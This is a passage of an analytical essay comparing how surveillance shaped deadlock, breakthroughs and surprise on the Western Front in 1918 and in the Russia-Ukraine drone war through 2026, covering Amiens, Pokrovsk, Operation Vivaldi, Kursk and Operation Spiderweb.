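The German offensive of 21 March 1918, Operation Michael, went much further with hardly any tanks. The gunners used a limited form of the Pulkowski method, and the infantry advanced by infiltration, in which small groups slipped past strongpoints and left them to the troops behind. Fog hid the first assault. The Germans advanced about 65 kilometres at the deepest point, and each side lost roughly a quarter of a million men. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Generals’ War* blames the failure on Erich Ludendorff, the general who directed the offensive, because he had no goal beyond the breakthrough.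 He told a fellow commander: "We'll make a hole. The rest will follow." His troops took much useless land but failed to take Amiens, on which the British depended for supplies.

Both sides also tried to hide things from the camera. Boghardt (2007), reviewing Finnegan's history, describes Allied camouflage units that disguised gun positions and built wooden tanks. The French units recruited Cubist painters. Allied interpreters viewed pairs of photographs through a stereoscope, which showed the relief of the ground and sometimes exposed German camouflage.

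Before the Battle of Amiens, General Henry Rawlinson's British Fourth Army almost doubled in secret to fourteen infantry divisions, according to 1914-1918-online's *Amiens, Battle of*. The hardest part was moving the Canadian Corps, a force of 118,000 that the Germans knew as assault troops. Rawlinson believed the Germans would expect an attack wherever they identified the corps.

The British therefore sent two Canadian battalions, two medical stations and some Canadian wireless operators north to Flanders, where their signals would suggest that the rest of the Canadians were following. Near Arras, tanks manoeuvred in daylight as a decoy. At Amiens, troops moved at night and aircraft flew low to drown the noise of the tanks. A sudden wireless silence would have warned the Germans, so the British had also introduced "silent days", which made quiet periods harder to interpret.

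Powell concludes that the Germans were more confused than deceived. On 4 August their high command noted that two Canadian divisions had left the line at Arras. German intelligence also detected Canadians in Flanders. One Canadian division reported that lorries and heavy guns had moved by day and that the enemy had certainly seen some of them. Prisoners said afterwards that they had expected an attack, though not so soon. Yet the German staff did not put these signs together in time, and on the morning of 8 August its maps still showed all four Canadian divisions around Arras.

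The Canadians advanced 13 kilometres that day. By the night of 11 August, according to the Canadian War Museum's *Canada and the First World War*, most of the offensive had halted because German reinforcements had arrived and the attackers had outrun their artillery. The Vimy Foundation puts Canadian Corps losses at 11,822 and German losses at 75,000 killed, wounded or captured. The Canadian figure covers only one of the attacking corps, so these figures can't be used to compare the two sides' total losses.

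### Why the advances stopped

Some explanations of the deadlock begin with firepower, but firepower and observation do not fully explain it. In 1899 the Polish banker Jan Bloch predicted that modern weapons would make offensive manoeuvre all but impossible, and for three years of the war he seemed right. Observation made firepower more effective by letting guns hit targets far behind the front. Yet the front moved in 1918, when armies had more guns and many more photographs than in 1916.

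Others blame slow communications and exhausted attackers. Paddy Griffith, whom Powell cites, held that poor communications prevented a decisive breakthrough. The evidence from Amiens fits this view. A wireless message from a force of armoured lorries took nearly two and a half hours to reach Canadian headquarters, and a pigeon from another armoured unit took about three and a half. The British had 414 tanks available on the first day, 145 on the second, 85 on the third, 38 on the fourth and six on the fifth. This decline is a poor measure of the effect of German fire, because the tanks of 1918 broke down constantly.

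A third school blames poor methods. Zabecki describes French officers who expected aggressive spirit to overcome firepower, and staffs who reduced an attack to a formula of guns and riflemen per hundred metres of front. He also cites the British general Hubert Essame, who asked how the Germans advanced so much deeper without tanks in spring 1918 if tanks were the answer that year.

These accounts conflict less if breaking into a position and breaking out of it are separate problems. Cambrai, Michael and Amiens show that better methods largely solved the problem of breaking in. They did not solve the problem of breaking out, because in each battle the attackers still walked, their guns were mostly horse-drawn and the defender's reserves came by train. By the summer of 1918 Foch had accepted this limit and planned a series of fairly shallow attacks on different parts of the line, so that the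 Germans would have no time to recover between them.

The German army was also weakening, so a worse plan might have worked too. This makes it harder to attribute the Allies' successes to their methods. Ludendorff called 8 August the army's "black day" but traced the collapse to an earlier loss of discipline. The British took more prisoners between 6 and 12 August than in the previous nine months.

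### Biddle's modern system

Stephen Biddle gives methods the largest role. He argues in *Military Power* (2004) that firepower had made mass movement in the open suicidal by 1914, and that later technology has only increased the distance at which exposed troops can be killed. In his view, armies have survived since 1918 by using what he calls the modern system, in which soldiers spread out, use cover and concealment, and advance in small groups while other weapons suppress enemy fire. Infantry, artillery and tanks protect one another. Defenders use similar methods and hold their positions in depth, with reserves behind them.

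It follows, according to his publisher, Princeton University Press, that new technology has opposite effects depending on how an army fights. A better gun kills many troops who advance in lines but does much less harm to troops who know how to avoid its fire. If he is right, whether sensors favour attack or defence depends on how skilled both armies are. One of his main cases is March 1918, when the Germans broke through although the available weapons should have favoured the defender. He attributes this to German skill and British mistakes.

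Biddle does not claim that skill always wins. A 2005 review of *Military Power* describes his theory as giving doctrine as large a role as numbers and technology. *Biddle* (2006), a Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post on the book, notes that he accepts, in his chapter on the 1991 Gulf War, that the coalition's technology would probably have brought victory however the two sides had fought.

Amiens raises the same difficulty. About 75,000 attackers with 2,000 guns faced 37,000 defenders with 530, so numbers alone might have been enough. The new methods also depended on new equipment. Predicted fire was a way of using guns, but it needed surveyors, cameras and microphones, so it is hard to say how much of its success came from doctrine and how much from technology. March 1918 is no better as a test of Biddle's theory, because the Germans had also massed far more men and guns than the British opposite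 them, and fog helped them.

Dispersal, which Biddle would advise, also had limits. During the Third Battle of Ypres in 1917, the Germans scattered their infantry among shell holes to escape the bombardment. British photo interpreters noticed the paths that men had worn behind the occupied holes, and the artillery shifted its fire onto them. Slater reports that German casualties rose and the defence lost its cohesion.

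### Night, minutes and railways

At Cambrai and Amiens, troops relied on darkness to hide their final moves. Infrared cameras and radar work at night, and radar also sees through cloud, so darkness would do far less to hide a build-up like Rawlinson's today. An enemy might still misread what it detected, as the Germans did with the partial evidence they had before Amiens. Nobody can tell from that battle whether ten times as many sightings would have corrected their mistake or added to their confusion.

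The speed of modern targeting is even harder to compare. In 1918, photographs were most dangerous to things that would still be in the same place several hours later, such as guns, trenches and mortar pits. A squad that kept moving was fairly safe from them, and infiltration relied on this, because machine-gunners had to see the squad for themselves and often could not. A drone that finds the squad and directs a shell or bomb onto it within minutes removes this safety, and no army in 1918 faced anything like it. Biddle's modern system combines cover, concealment and dispersal, and the war does not show how well cover and dispersal work without concealment.

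Attackers today also avoid some of the problems they faced in the war. They have radios, vehicles and drones, so they need not lose contact with their artillery after the first few kilometres. They may also be able to see much further behind the front. In 1916, the trains that brought up the defender's reserves ran largely out of sight of the attacker's gunners. Bruchmüller assigned some long-range guns to hit reserves and rail centres, but they could reach only part of the network. An attacker who can watch the roads and railways far behind the front, and strike what moves on them, threatens the reserves that stopped nearly every offensive of the war.

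## The drone front line in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine use drones to attack lorries on roads tens of kilometres behind the enemy's line. Even so, neither army has moved the front more than a few dozen kilometres since November 2022. Riddle's *Can the Russia-Ukraine war transition to maneuver warfare?* dates the last major shift to that month, when Ukraine retook the part of Kherson region on the right bank of the Dnipro.

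Most of the detailed evidence comes from two groups. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research organisation, maps the front every day. Meduza (2026), a news outlet that the Russian authorities have banned, draws its map using only video that its analysts can match to a location. The two agree on most events but disagree about their overall significance.

### How the kill zone works

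Crews in cellars and dugouts some way behind the front fly small reconnaissance drones over it and stream the video to command posts. Ukrainian units feed the video into Delta, battle software that combines it with data from other sensors and the positions of weapons on one live map. *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (ISW, 2026) reports that the defence ministry made Delta mandatory for all units in August 2025. The shared map lets one crew spot a vehicle and another attack it.

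The usual weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft with an explosive charge that a pilot steers into the target using live video from its camera. Heavier drones drop bombs. Mines slow vehicles so that drones can hit them, and artillery can still fire when rain or fog grounds drones. ISW calls the combination of drones, older weapons and deep fortifications a "tactical reconnaissance strike complex".

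Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research organisation, reported in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (2025) that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's FPV drones fail to reach their target. But the drones are cheap enough to send one after another. Five drones have an 83% chance of at least one hit if each has a 30% chance, and a 67% chance if each has a 20% chance. This method depends on reconnaissance crews finding the target and keeping it in view between attempts.

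Jamming is the main reason for the misses, and engineers have found two ways round it. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable many kilometres long, which carries the pilot's signals instead of a radio link. Others use machine vision, software that recognises the target in the camera image. Meduza's *Panic in the rear* describes how this works on the Hornet, an American-made drone that Ukraine uses against roads far behind the front. An operator connected through a chain of relays picks the target, and the drone steers itself over the last few hundred metres. Russia tried something similar on its Lancet drones, and their accuracy against moving, camouflaged targets got worse.

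In 2023 the zone in which drones could do all this was a few kilometres deep. In November 2025 ISW's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk* put it at 20 kilometres from the front line, and in May 2026 ISW gave 15 to 25. These figures cover one side of the line, so the whole zone is roughly 30 to 50 kilometres wide. ISW defines the zone by an "elevated risk" from drones but sets no threshold for that risk. Meduza distinguishes a "middle rear", 20 to 50 kilometres back, to which both armies have retreated. In May 2026 Russian officials and military bloggers reported Ukrainian drones hitting vehicles more than 160 kilometres behind the front, but a lorry that far back is still far more likely to reach its destination than one within 20 kilometres.

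Estimates of the harm drones do are rough, because nobody can inspect most of the dead. In March 2025 a Ukrainian member of parliament told The New York Times that drones caused about 70% of casualties on both sides. Watling and Reynolds attributed 60 to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment to small drones. Both figures rely heavily on Ukrainian accounts, and they may overstate the share due to drones because drones, unlike shells and mines, film their own hits.

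### From tank columns to groups of three

Russia began the war with columns of tanks. By late 2024, according to ISW, Ukraine's drones had made large mechanised attacks and dense infantry assaults ineffective, because drone crews saw the vehicles gathering and often broke up the attack before it reached the Ukrainian line. In the district around Pokrovsk, a supply hub in the Donetsk region, Russia had lost at least five divisions' worth of armoured vehicles. Its commanders then tried motorcycles, golf carts and buggies, which were faster, until newer Ukrainian drones caused too many losses among those as well. In August 2026, in a Carnegie Endowment discussion (2026), Dara Massicot said armoured manoeuvre was at a stalemate because neither side could really use tanks any more, but she would not call the war as a whole a stalemate.

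Infiltration replaced these attacks. One to three soldiers move on foot through tree lines, buildings and underground passages and try to slip between Ukrainian positions to a meeting point behind them. Once about a squad has gathered there, it attacks a strongpoint. Commanders follow the soldiers on drone video and direct them, as Meduza's analysts put it, "literally like pieces in a video game". The result is what ISW calls a "pointillist" front, in which Russian and Ukrainian posts are mixed together and neither army holds a continuous line.

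A tank company can therefore no longer hide, but three men in a cellar still can to some extent. A soldier on foot is small, can stop under a tree, and may not be worth a drone if the crew has other targets. Many infiltrators die on the way, however, and Psaropoulos (2026) reports in *Russia lost 68,000 troops in November to seize 20 sq km* that Ukraine has become better at intercepting them.

ISW's counts show how slowly territory changes hands. *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (Critical Threats, 2026) gives the count for October 2026, and *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) reports ISW's count for November.

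| Period | Russian advance, square kilometres a day |
|---|---|
| January to April 2025 | 9.8 |
| All of 2025 | 13.2 |
| January to April 2026, without infiltrated areas | 2.9 |
| 1 January to 21 May 2026, with infiltrated areas | 4.6 |
| October 2026, net | −0.9 |
| November 2026, net | under 0.7 |

Russia took 13.2 square kilometres of Ukraine a day in 2025, or about 4,800 over the year, which is less than 1% of the country. Spread evenly along a 1,200-kilometre front, the daily gain is an advance of 11 metres. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Analysis shows Russia made most territorial gains in 2025* (2026) gives a higher total of over 5,600 square kilometres, based on an analysis by the news agency AFP that also counts land Moscow merely claims.

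Re: Russia estimates that more than 400,000 Russian soldiers were killed or wounded in 2025, roughly 100 for each square kilometre gained. Ukraine's General Staff counted 68,104 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded in November 2026, when Russian troops seized or consolidated 197 square kilometres, or about 350 casualties for each. The General Staff has an interest in reporting a high number, and its count covers the whole front, including soldiers who were defending.

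The maps are uncertain too. For the week of 18 to 25 November 2025, ISW's data show a Russian gain of about 330 square kilometres, while the Ukrainian mapping group DeepState counted 128. According to Russia Matters' *The Russia-Ukraine War Report Card, Nov. 26, 2025* (2025), ISW's staff said they had corrected their line to match Ukrainian reports and there had been no sudden Russian push. For all of November, DeepState counted about 505 square kilometres, as Goyette (2025) reported in *Ukraine war latest*, while AFP's analysis of ISW data gave more than 700. Infiltration adds to the uncertainty because analysts must decide whether a village with Russian soldiers in a few of its cellars has changed hands. A difference of a few dozen square kilometres between two months may not reflect a real change.

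Russia's advance slowed too much between 2025 and 2026 for mapping alone to explain. Even if infiltrated areas count as Russian, the pace in early 2026 was less than half that of a year earlier.

### Cutting the roads to Pokrovsk

The advance on Pokrovsk shows how an army can gain ground against dense drone defences. Russian troops needed 21 months to cover the 39 kilometres from Avdiivka to the town, about 60 metres a day. They began with frontal assaults in March 2024, which failed, and tried to envelop the town that autumn. They advanced faster in 2025, after months of attacks on the town's supply roads.

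Military writers call this battlefield air interdiction, which means using air power just behind the front to affect the fighting at the front soon afterwards. Russia did it with small drones instead of bombers, and its crews did not need to destroy any bridges. In late April 2025 they began hunting single vehicles with fibre-optic drones, which Ukrainian jammers could not stop. "Sleeper" drones landed and waited to ambush passing vehicles. Larger "motherships" carried small drones towards distant roads and released them. Some of the strikes on the highway from Kramatorsk to Dobropillia, north of Pokrovsk, fell 40 to 50 kilometres behind the line, and by mid-July Ukrainian officials had to restrict civilian traffic there.

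Ukrainian soldiers had to walk 10 to 15 kilometres to their positions. At an ordinary walking pace that takes two and a half to four hours, most of it within reach of drones, and wounded soldiers had to make the same journey back. Ukraine sent supplies by heavy drone and small unmanned ground vehicle. Some brigades near Pokrovsk reported that the ground vehicles did nearly half of their supply work, though Russian crews hunted these vehicles too.

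Soldiers defending a trench can stay still, but their food, ammunition and replacements have to be brought to them. When sensors reach far enough behind the front, moving therefore becomes as dangerous for the defence as for an attacker. This qualifies the common argument that transparency favours whoever stays put.

Russia's second target was the drone crews. Rubikon, a special unit its defence ministry had formed in 2024, tracked down Ukrainian operators and launch points. Ukrainian crews had to dig deeper, change position often and leave immediately after each strike, so they flew less. When infiltrators appeared among them, they had to stop flying and fight with rifles. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in radio warfare, estimated that Russia sent about 40 Rubikon crews to the Pokrovsk sector. That so few people had such a large effect suggests that a drone defence depends heavily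 on skilled operators whom the enemy can find and kill.

ISW also judges that Russia could not have advanced in the Pokrovsk sector without large amounts of manpower and ordinary equipment, and it cites reports that Russia committed 170,000 to 220,000 troops there. Glide bombs, which are heavy bombs fitted with wings and a guidance kit, broke up fortified buildings that small drones could not damage. Even so, ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 26, 2025* (2025) found that after more than 118 days inside Pokrovsk, Russian forces had consolidated advances in only 66% of the town.

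Its fall did not lead to anything larger. Meduza reports that the Russians advanced up to 15 kilometres in the sector before stalling.

### Ukraine's counterattacks and Operation Vivaldi

Ukraine used a similar method in early 2026 and, unlike Russia, brought armoured vehicles back into the zone. It had prepared since late 2025 by concentrating drone strikes on Russian air defences. ISW has collected visual evidence of at least 107 strikes on launchers and radars since November 2025. With fewer of these working, Ukraine could send larger drones further and more often, and it used them to attack railways, fuel tankers and the highways to Crimea.

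Closer to the front, Ukrainian crews targeted Russian drone crews, as Rubikon had targeted theirs. Ukraine's drone forces reported targeting 117 launch positions on one day in May 2026. By then Ukraine also had 1.3 strike drones for each Russian one, according to a presidential official. A Russian military blogger claimed that before one attack in February, Ukraine flew 300 to 400 drones at once over a small sector 20 kilometres deep.

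This opened a gap in which vehicles could move. Ukrainian armour appeared behind the positions where observers had last seen Russians, by up to 19 kilometres near Oleksandrivka, in the south, in March and by two to five kilometres near Borova in May. ISW had argued since 2023 that an army could restore movement only by suppressing the enemy's drones and guns for a short time in one place, and it regards these attacks as a first sign that this can be done. ISW says that putting armour so close to the Russian drones had been "categorically impossible" in 2025.

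Ukraine did not keep all the ground its vehicles reached. Meduza puts the advances near Kupiansk and in the south at roughly 10 kilometres, and reports that in both places Russian reserves arrived before Ukraine could consolidate its gains. Most attacks on the Western Front after 1916 ended the same way. Long-range drones had made the reserves' journey more dangerous but had not stopped it. ISW thinks Russia probably reinforced the south with elite airborne troops and naval infantry from Donetsk, which weakened its main offensive there.

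Operation Vivaldi was larger and slower. Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps began it in May 2026 north of the town of Lyman to relieve pressure on the fortified cities of Sloviansk and Kramatorsk, but did not confirm it until 15 September. NV's *'First season' of four. What to know about the Vivaldi counteroffensive* (2026) reports that by then the corps had cleared 75 square kilometres and liberated another 10. The cleared ground was probably land that Russians had infiltrated but never controlled. By early November the total was 277 square kilometres, according to RFE/RL's *Ukraine's Quiet Counteroffensive* (2026).

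The commanders have kept their methods secret. Meduza's *Why neither Russia nor Ukraine can turn the tide of the war* (2026) uses the published videos to reconstruct months of "chipping away" at the units that supported the Russian infantry, chiefly drone operators and jamming crews. Ukrainian drones cut off their supplies. Small assault groups then advanced from the west, north and south, mainly by infiltration, to a depth of 10 to 15 kilometres.

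In *Ukraine's Vivaldi operation cleared 85 square kilometers near Lyman* (Mukhina, 2026), a soldier who took part says the hardest task was dislodging Russians who had dug in. Defenders in well-chosen positions could see an assault group crossing open ground and fight it at a distance. Cover and a good view still helped the defenders after months of bombardment had cut their supplies.

Some of the early claims went beyond the evidence. The corps commander said in September that his troops had driven the Russians back across the Chornyi Zherebets river. Meduza's *Ukraine's 'Operation Vivaldi' pushed Russian forces back around Lyman in the Donbas* (2026) found no confirmation, though it also reported that the Russian position had worsened. Russia meanwhile shifted its effort to a new push towards Sloviansk from further south, according to Thomas (2026) in *Vivaldi erased Russia's Lyman pincer.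 Now Moscow is pushing toward Sloviansk instead*.

### How much of this is due to sensing

Re: Russia blames the deadlock on drones, which control the lower airspace so completely that neither side can concentrate large forces without the other detecting and attacking them. That is probably the best single explanation of the front in 2026, but it explains less well why the front stopped moving in the first place. SCEEUS's *Strategic positional deadlock* dates the deadlock to the autumn of 2023, when FPV drones were still scarce. In the summer of 2023 Ukraine committed between 12 and 20 brigades to an offensive in the south and gained almost nothing against deep minefields, trenches and artillery. Reconnaissance drones directed much of the artillery fire, so sensing already mattered, but drones carrying explosives were not yet the main danger.

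In the autumn of 2022, good sensors on both sides did not prevent a breakthrough against a thin defence. Both armies had reconnaissance drones, and Ukraine had satellite pictures from its allies, yet Ukrainian troops retook most of the Kharkiv region within weeks because the Russian forces there were few and poorly prepared. Cheap precision weapons later made such breakthroughs harder by giving an army with few infantry a way to stop large numbers of attackers.

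The effects of sensing and strike cannot be separated neatly, because an FPV drone is both a camera and a weapon. Fog comes closest to a natural experiment. A senior Ukrainian officer reported that 30 to 40 Russians could infiltrate Pokrovsk in fog or rain, but no more than 10 in clear weather, when Ukrainian crews could fly freely. On those figures, drones were stopping perhaps three-quarters of the Russians who might have got through. But fog removes the camera and the weapon together, and the comparison does not account for Russians who chose to wait for fog. In thick fog, some drove into the town on motorcycles and battered vehicles. ISW still considers the weather a contributing factor and the attacks on the supply roads more decisive.

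Fixed-wing drones cope with some kinds of bad weather better than small helicopters, so this advantage may shrink. Both armies also lose hiding places when the leaves fall.

The effects of troop shortages are hard to separate from those of drones, because each makes the other worse. Ukraine is short of infantry, so it relies on drones to hold long stretches of the front. Russian drones force its infantry to spread out, and Russian infiltrators get through the gaps. The gaps around Pokrovsk fit the ten-sector model, in which small forces on both sides favoured the attacker. A better-manned Ukrainian line facing the same sensors might have let far fewer Russians through. ISW says more troops alone would not be enough while Russian drones could stop them from reaching the front.

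The causes of Russia's slowdown in 2026 are also unclear. Ukrainian commanders claim that Russian losses have exceeded recruitment since December 2025, and Western officials told Bloomberg that Russia lost about 9,000 more soldiers in January than it replaced. The economist Janis Kluge, whom Smart and Pfarrer cite, estimates from Russian budget data that about 263,000 people signed contracts in the first nine months of 2026, nearly 10% fewer than a year earlier. Meduza's own casualty research stops at the end of 2025, too early to confirm or refute the Ukrainian claim. If the claim is right, part of the slowdown comes from a shortage of trained men, and better sensors would be only one of several reasons for that shortage.

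On 1 February 2026 the American company SpaceX cut off Russian units that had been using its Starlink satellite internet service without permission. Russian command suffered, and drone crews had to switch to larger antennas that Ukrainian observers could spot more easily. Russia also lost the link it had used to guide long-range drones onto moving vehicles on the road from Pokrovsk to Dnipro. But Ukraine had begun its southern counterattack by 29 January, after months of preparation. ISW therefore calls the cut-off a catalyst, which seems fair. The cut-off also shows how quickly persistent sensing can lapse, since one company's decision ended part of an army's rear-area surveillance in a day.

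### Is it a stalemate?

By the spring of 2026 several commentators thought the war had turned in Ukraine's favour. Russia Matters' *Has the Russian-Ukraine War Reached a Turning Point Favoring Ukraine?* (2026) collects their statements. In May ISW called the battlefield only "partially transparent" and the war "far from stalemated". It expected small units to move more until Russia found a way to counter the new methods, and it warned that Ukraine's opportunity might not last long.

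Meduza's *What the fourth year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine revealed* (2026) concluded that neither army had a credible way of breaking the deadlock, and Operation Vivaldi did not change Meduza's view. In November it found "not even a hint of maneuver warfare" in the operation, whose depth it considered typical of this stage of the war. By contrast, Giorgi Revishvili's *Operation Vivaldi* (2026) presents the operation as proof that manoeuvre remains possible with careful planning, secrecy and tactical ingenuity.

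This dispute is partly about the meaning of "manoeuvre". Revishvili uses the word for a well-planned advance of 10 to 15 kilometres. Meduza reserves it for fast movement by large forces deep into the enemy's rear, which ISW agrees neither army can do yet. ISW and Meduza also disagree about the trend. ISW sees the counterattacks of 2026 as early steps towards larger ones, while Meduza sees the same 10-kilometre advance repeated. The evidence since May favours Meduza on the depth of advances but ISW on the direction of the trend, at least until the autumn, because Russia lost ground overall in both September and October.

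T. X. Hammes, a retired US Marine colonel, predicted something like this front before the invasion, in *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again* (2021). He argued that cheap drones and near-constant surveillance would favour the defender, because an attacker has to move and whatever moves gives off signals. The failure of massed armour strongly supports him. So do Russian losses per square kilometre, the closest thing the war offers to a measure of the offence-defence balance. The main difficulty for his argument is Pokrovsk, which the defenders lost largely because they too had to move. But his claim is about tactical defence, the fight at the line itself, and there it has held up. Even the successful attackers of 2025 and 2026 first had to spend months cutting off the defenders' supplies or disabling their surveillance.

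Stephen Biddle has been the best-known sceptic of the idea that drones transformed the war. In his 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article "Back in the Trenches", he pointed out that armies in the world wars had lost tanks at similar or higher rates than those in Ukraine, for instance at Amiens. In his account, Ukraine broke through in 2022 where the Russian defences were shallow and undermanned, and failed in 2023 where they were deep and well prepared. This follows from his theory that skill matters more than weapons.

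Since Biddle wrote, a 20-kilometre kill zone has pushed artillery and supplies much further back than they were in 2023, and tanks have almost disappeared from attacks. Yet the methods that worked at Pokrovsk and in Vivaldi closely resemble his modern system, except that attackers mostly had to suppress drone crews. The fighting gives less support to his expectation that a skilled army will turn such methods into a breakthrough. Perhaps neither army has been skilled enough, as Biddle might answer, or perhaps sensing has raised the required skill beyond what either can reach. The war does not provide a test of these explanations, because no large, well-trained and fully manned army has attacked through a modern kill zone.

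The latest counts of territory conflict. By ISW's figures Russia made a small net gain in November 2026, while Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, recorded a net Russian loss for the sixth week running in the week to 30 November. The same analyst, Ivan Torres, judges it very likely that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas has run out of strength. He also thinks Ukraine has probably paused its own attacks, since it took no ground that week after gaining 61 square kilometres in the previous three. Russian troops took about 14 square kilometres north and north-east of Kharkiv that week. The ground was beginning to freeze, which makes it easier for vehicles to move off-road.

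## Surprise and deception under constant watch

Ukraine twice surprised Russia even though, by 2024, drones watched the front so closely that many observers thought neither army could surprise the other on a large scale. In August 2024 about 11,000 Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region and advanced up to 35 kilometres. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched small drones from lorries inside Russia and destroyed bombers at air bases as far away as Siberia. Armies also achieved surprise in 1917 and 1918 despite daily air photography, but it then took hours to act on a photograph, a delay Ukraine could not count on.

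### What Russia knew about Kursk

Some Russian officers had expected an attack on Kursk for months. The Moscow Times' *Russian Army Knew of Possible Ukrainian Incursion* (2024) summarises The Guardian's account of papers from abandoned Russian buildings in the region. In January the officers noted the "potential for a breakthrough at the state border". In February they predicted a rapid push up to 80 kilometres into Russia from Sumy, the neighbouring Ukrainian region. In mid-June, seven weeks before the attack, they warned that Ukraine meant to take the town of Sudzha, which it later did, and hit a bridge over the Seim river to disrupt Russian supplies. Nobody has independently verified the papers, and most of them come from a single rifle company, whose officers may have given the warnings just to get reinforcements.

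The Kyiv Independent's *Gerasimov ignored intelligence warnings* relays a Bloomberg report that warnings of troops gathering near the border also reached Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's General Staff, and other top officials, who seemingly dismissed them up to two weeks before the attack. Nobody briefed President Putin, according to the report. Bloomberg's source, a person close to the Kremlin, also said that patience with Gerasimov was running out, so a quarrel over blame may have influenced the account. If the report is right, Russia had far more time than it needed, since two days' warning was enough to spoil a six-to-one concentration in the simple model of a border build-up.

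The reasons the commanders did so little can only be inferred. The Wilson Center's *Ukraine's Gains in Kursk Show How Official Loyalty Overrides Truth in Russia* blames a deep-rooted reluctance to report bad news upwards. *Ukraine's Kursk Incursion* (Evans, 2025), an ISW assessment, adds that Russian forces had repelled small cross-border raids in 2023 and March 2024, which may have made a much larger one hard to imagine. *How Ukraine Overcame the Transparent Battlefield to Achieve Operational Surprise in Kursk*, by the US Army analysts Boyer and Becker (2024), suggests that Russia's leaders probably trusted their nuclear weapons to deter any invasion.

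Ukraine also gave an innocent explanation for its troops, which was plausible because it was partly true. Tsuba's *Commander-in-Chief Oleksandr Syrsky tells the details of the Russian offensive* summarises an interview in which Ukraine's top general says Russia had planned to attack both Kharkiv and Sumy in 2024. By his account, when the Kharkiv attack stalled, Russia moved troops there from the Sumy direction, leaving only border units and some rear troops. This gap gave the Ukrainian command the idea for the operation. According to The Insider's *The Kursk gambit*, Kyiv reportedly continued to play up the threat to Sumy, which explained why it was sending forces there.

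Boyer and Becker describe how else Ukraine hid its plan to attack Kursk. Ukraine gathered its force where the roads led to both Kharkiv and Kursk, and its leaders said publicly that they could not attack before spring 2025. The army announced that its 61st Mechanised Brigade was going to Vovchansk, in the Kharkiv sector. When the brigade's senior officers learned that they were going into Russia, they thought the Russian destination was the bluff. General Syrskyi planned the attack with only a few senior officers, probably face to face so that Russia had no messages to intercept. Soldiers told reporters that they had learned of the attack only hours beforehand.

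A cover story can deceive even an enemy with excellent cameras. In the example of the launcher alarm, a government raised its estimate of the chance of attack from 5% to 33% when it saw the launchers move, because a peaceful rival would have moved them only 10% of the time. If a government also starts at 5% but believes that a peaceful neighbour would mass troops 60% of the time, purely for defence, a satellite picture of the troops raises its estimate to only about 8%. Sharper pictures would not help, since the government already knows that the troops are there.

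Russia could also see less around Kursk than on the main front. Boyer and Becker point out that it had fewer small drones and jammers there, and that conscripts operated much of what it had. Ukrainian crews used FPV drones to bring down Orlans, Russia's main reconnaissance drones. According to Russian military bloggers cited by Evans, once the attack began, Ukrainian units repeatedly found Russian positions with drones, jammed the defenders' radios and drones, struck the positions with FPVs and sent in small mechanised groups to hold them.

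Kursk is therefore weak evidence about places like Pokrovsk, where both armies had far more drones in the air, but much better evidence against the broader claim that satellites and a few scattered drones now rule out an attack by 11,000 soldiers.

### How the incursion ended

Boyer and Becker put the ground Ukraine held after 18 days at 490 square miles, about 1,270 square kilometres. That is roughly 70 square kilometres a day, five times Russia's average daily gain along the whole front in 2025. Evans cites Ukrainian officials who estimated that Russia also had about 11,000 people in the region, probably including conscripts and border guards, so Ukraine did not outnumber the defenders overall. But Ukraine could choose where to concentrate its forces, and the defenders were badly trained and spread along a border that Moscow had treated as dormant.

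By late August Russian reinforcements were arriving and the front was settling. Ukrainian officials estimated that Russia had 30,000 to 45,000 troops there by mid-September and 78,000 by January 2025, including 11,000 North Koreans. Ukraine had no more than 30,000, even by high Western estimates. Russia had still retaken only 57% of the lost ground by early February.

Russia drove Ukraine out of most of its Kursk foothold by attacking the supply road, as it later did at Pokrovsk. Russian crews flew fibre-optic drones here too, and often landed drones beside the road from Sumy to Sudzha to ambush vehicles. The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Risks Losing Kursk Foothold as Russia Pushes Forward* (2025) reports that Ukraine held only 338 square kilometres by 9 March 2025. OSW's *Collapse of Ukrainian defences in Kursk region* (2025) describes troops abandoning heavy equipment because Russia had destroyed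 the bridges behind them, and cites reports that part of the force was cut off. The Insider found no evidence that Russia had encircled large numbers, and says most of the soldiers got home, often after walking 15 to 20 kilometres. The BBC's *Russia claims it has regained full control of Kursk from Ukraine* reports that Russia announced on 26 April that it had retaken the whole region, which Ukraine denied.

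Analysts disagree about whether the surprise incursion was worthwhile. Writing before the salient collapsed, Evans credited the incursion with tying down elite Russian units and reportedly stopping a planned attack on Sumy. The Insider, writing after most of the withdrawal, notes that Russia moved troops mainly from quieter sectors and that its advance towards Pokrovsk sped up after the incursion began. Ukraine lost more equipment than Russia, which is rare in this war. The Insider argues that a brief raid would have brought the same prisoners and lift in morale. That seems right to the extent that the advantage came from surprise, which was gone within about three weeks. After that, Ukraine was defending a narrow salient that depended on a few roads.

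### Operation Spiderweb

The second surprise came on 1 June 2025, when Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked four Russian air bases with 117 drones and no troops. President Zelensky said the operation took one year, six months and nine days from start to finish (Tyshchenko 2025, *Zelenskyy on Ukrainian operation targeting aircraft in Russia*). The SBU rented an office and a warehouse in the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, a block from the local headquarters of the FSB, Russia's security service. An official told the Associated Press that agents smuggled FPV drones into Russia and hid them under the roofs of small wooden houses carried on lorries. Operators then opened the roofs by remote control and the drones flew out.

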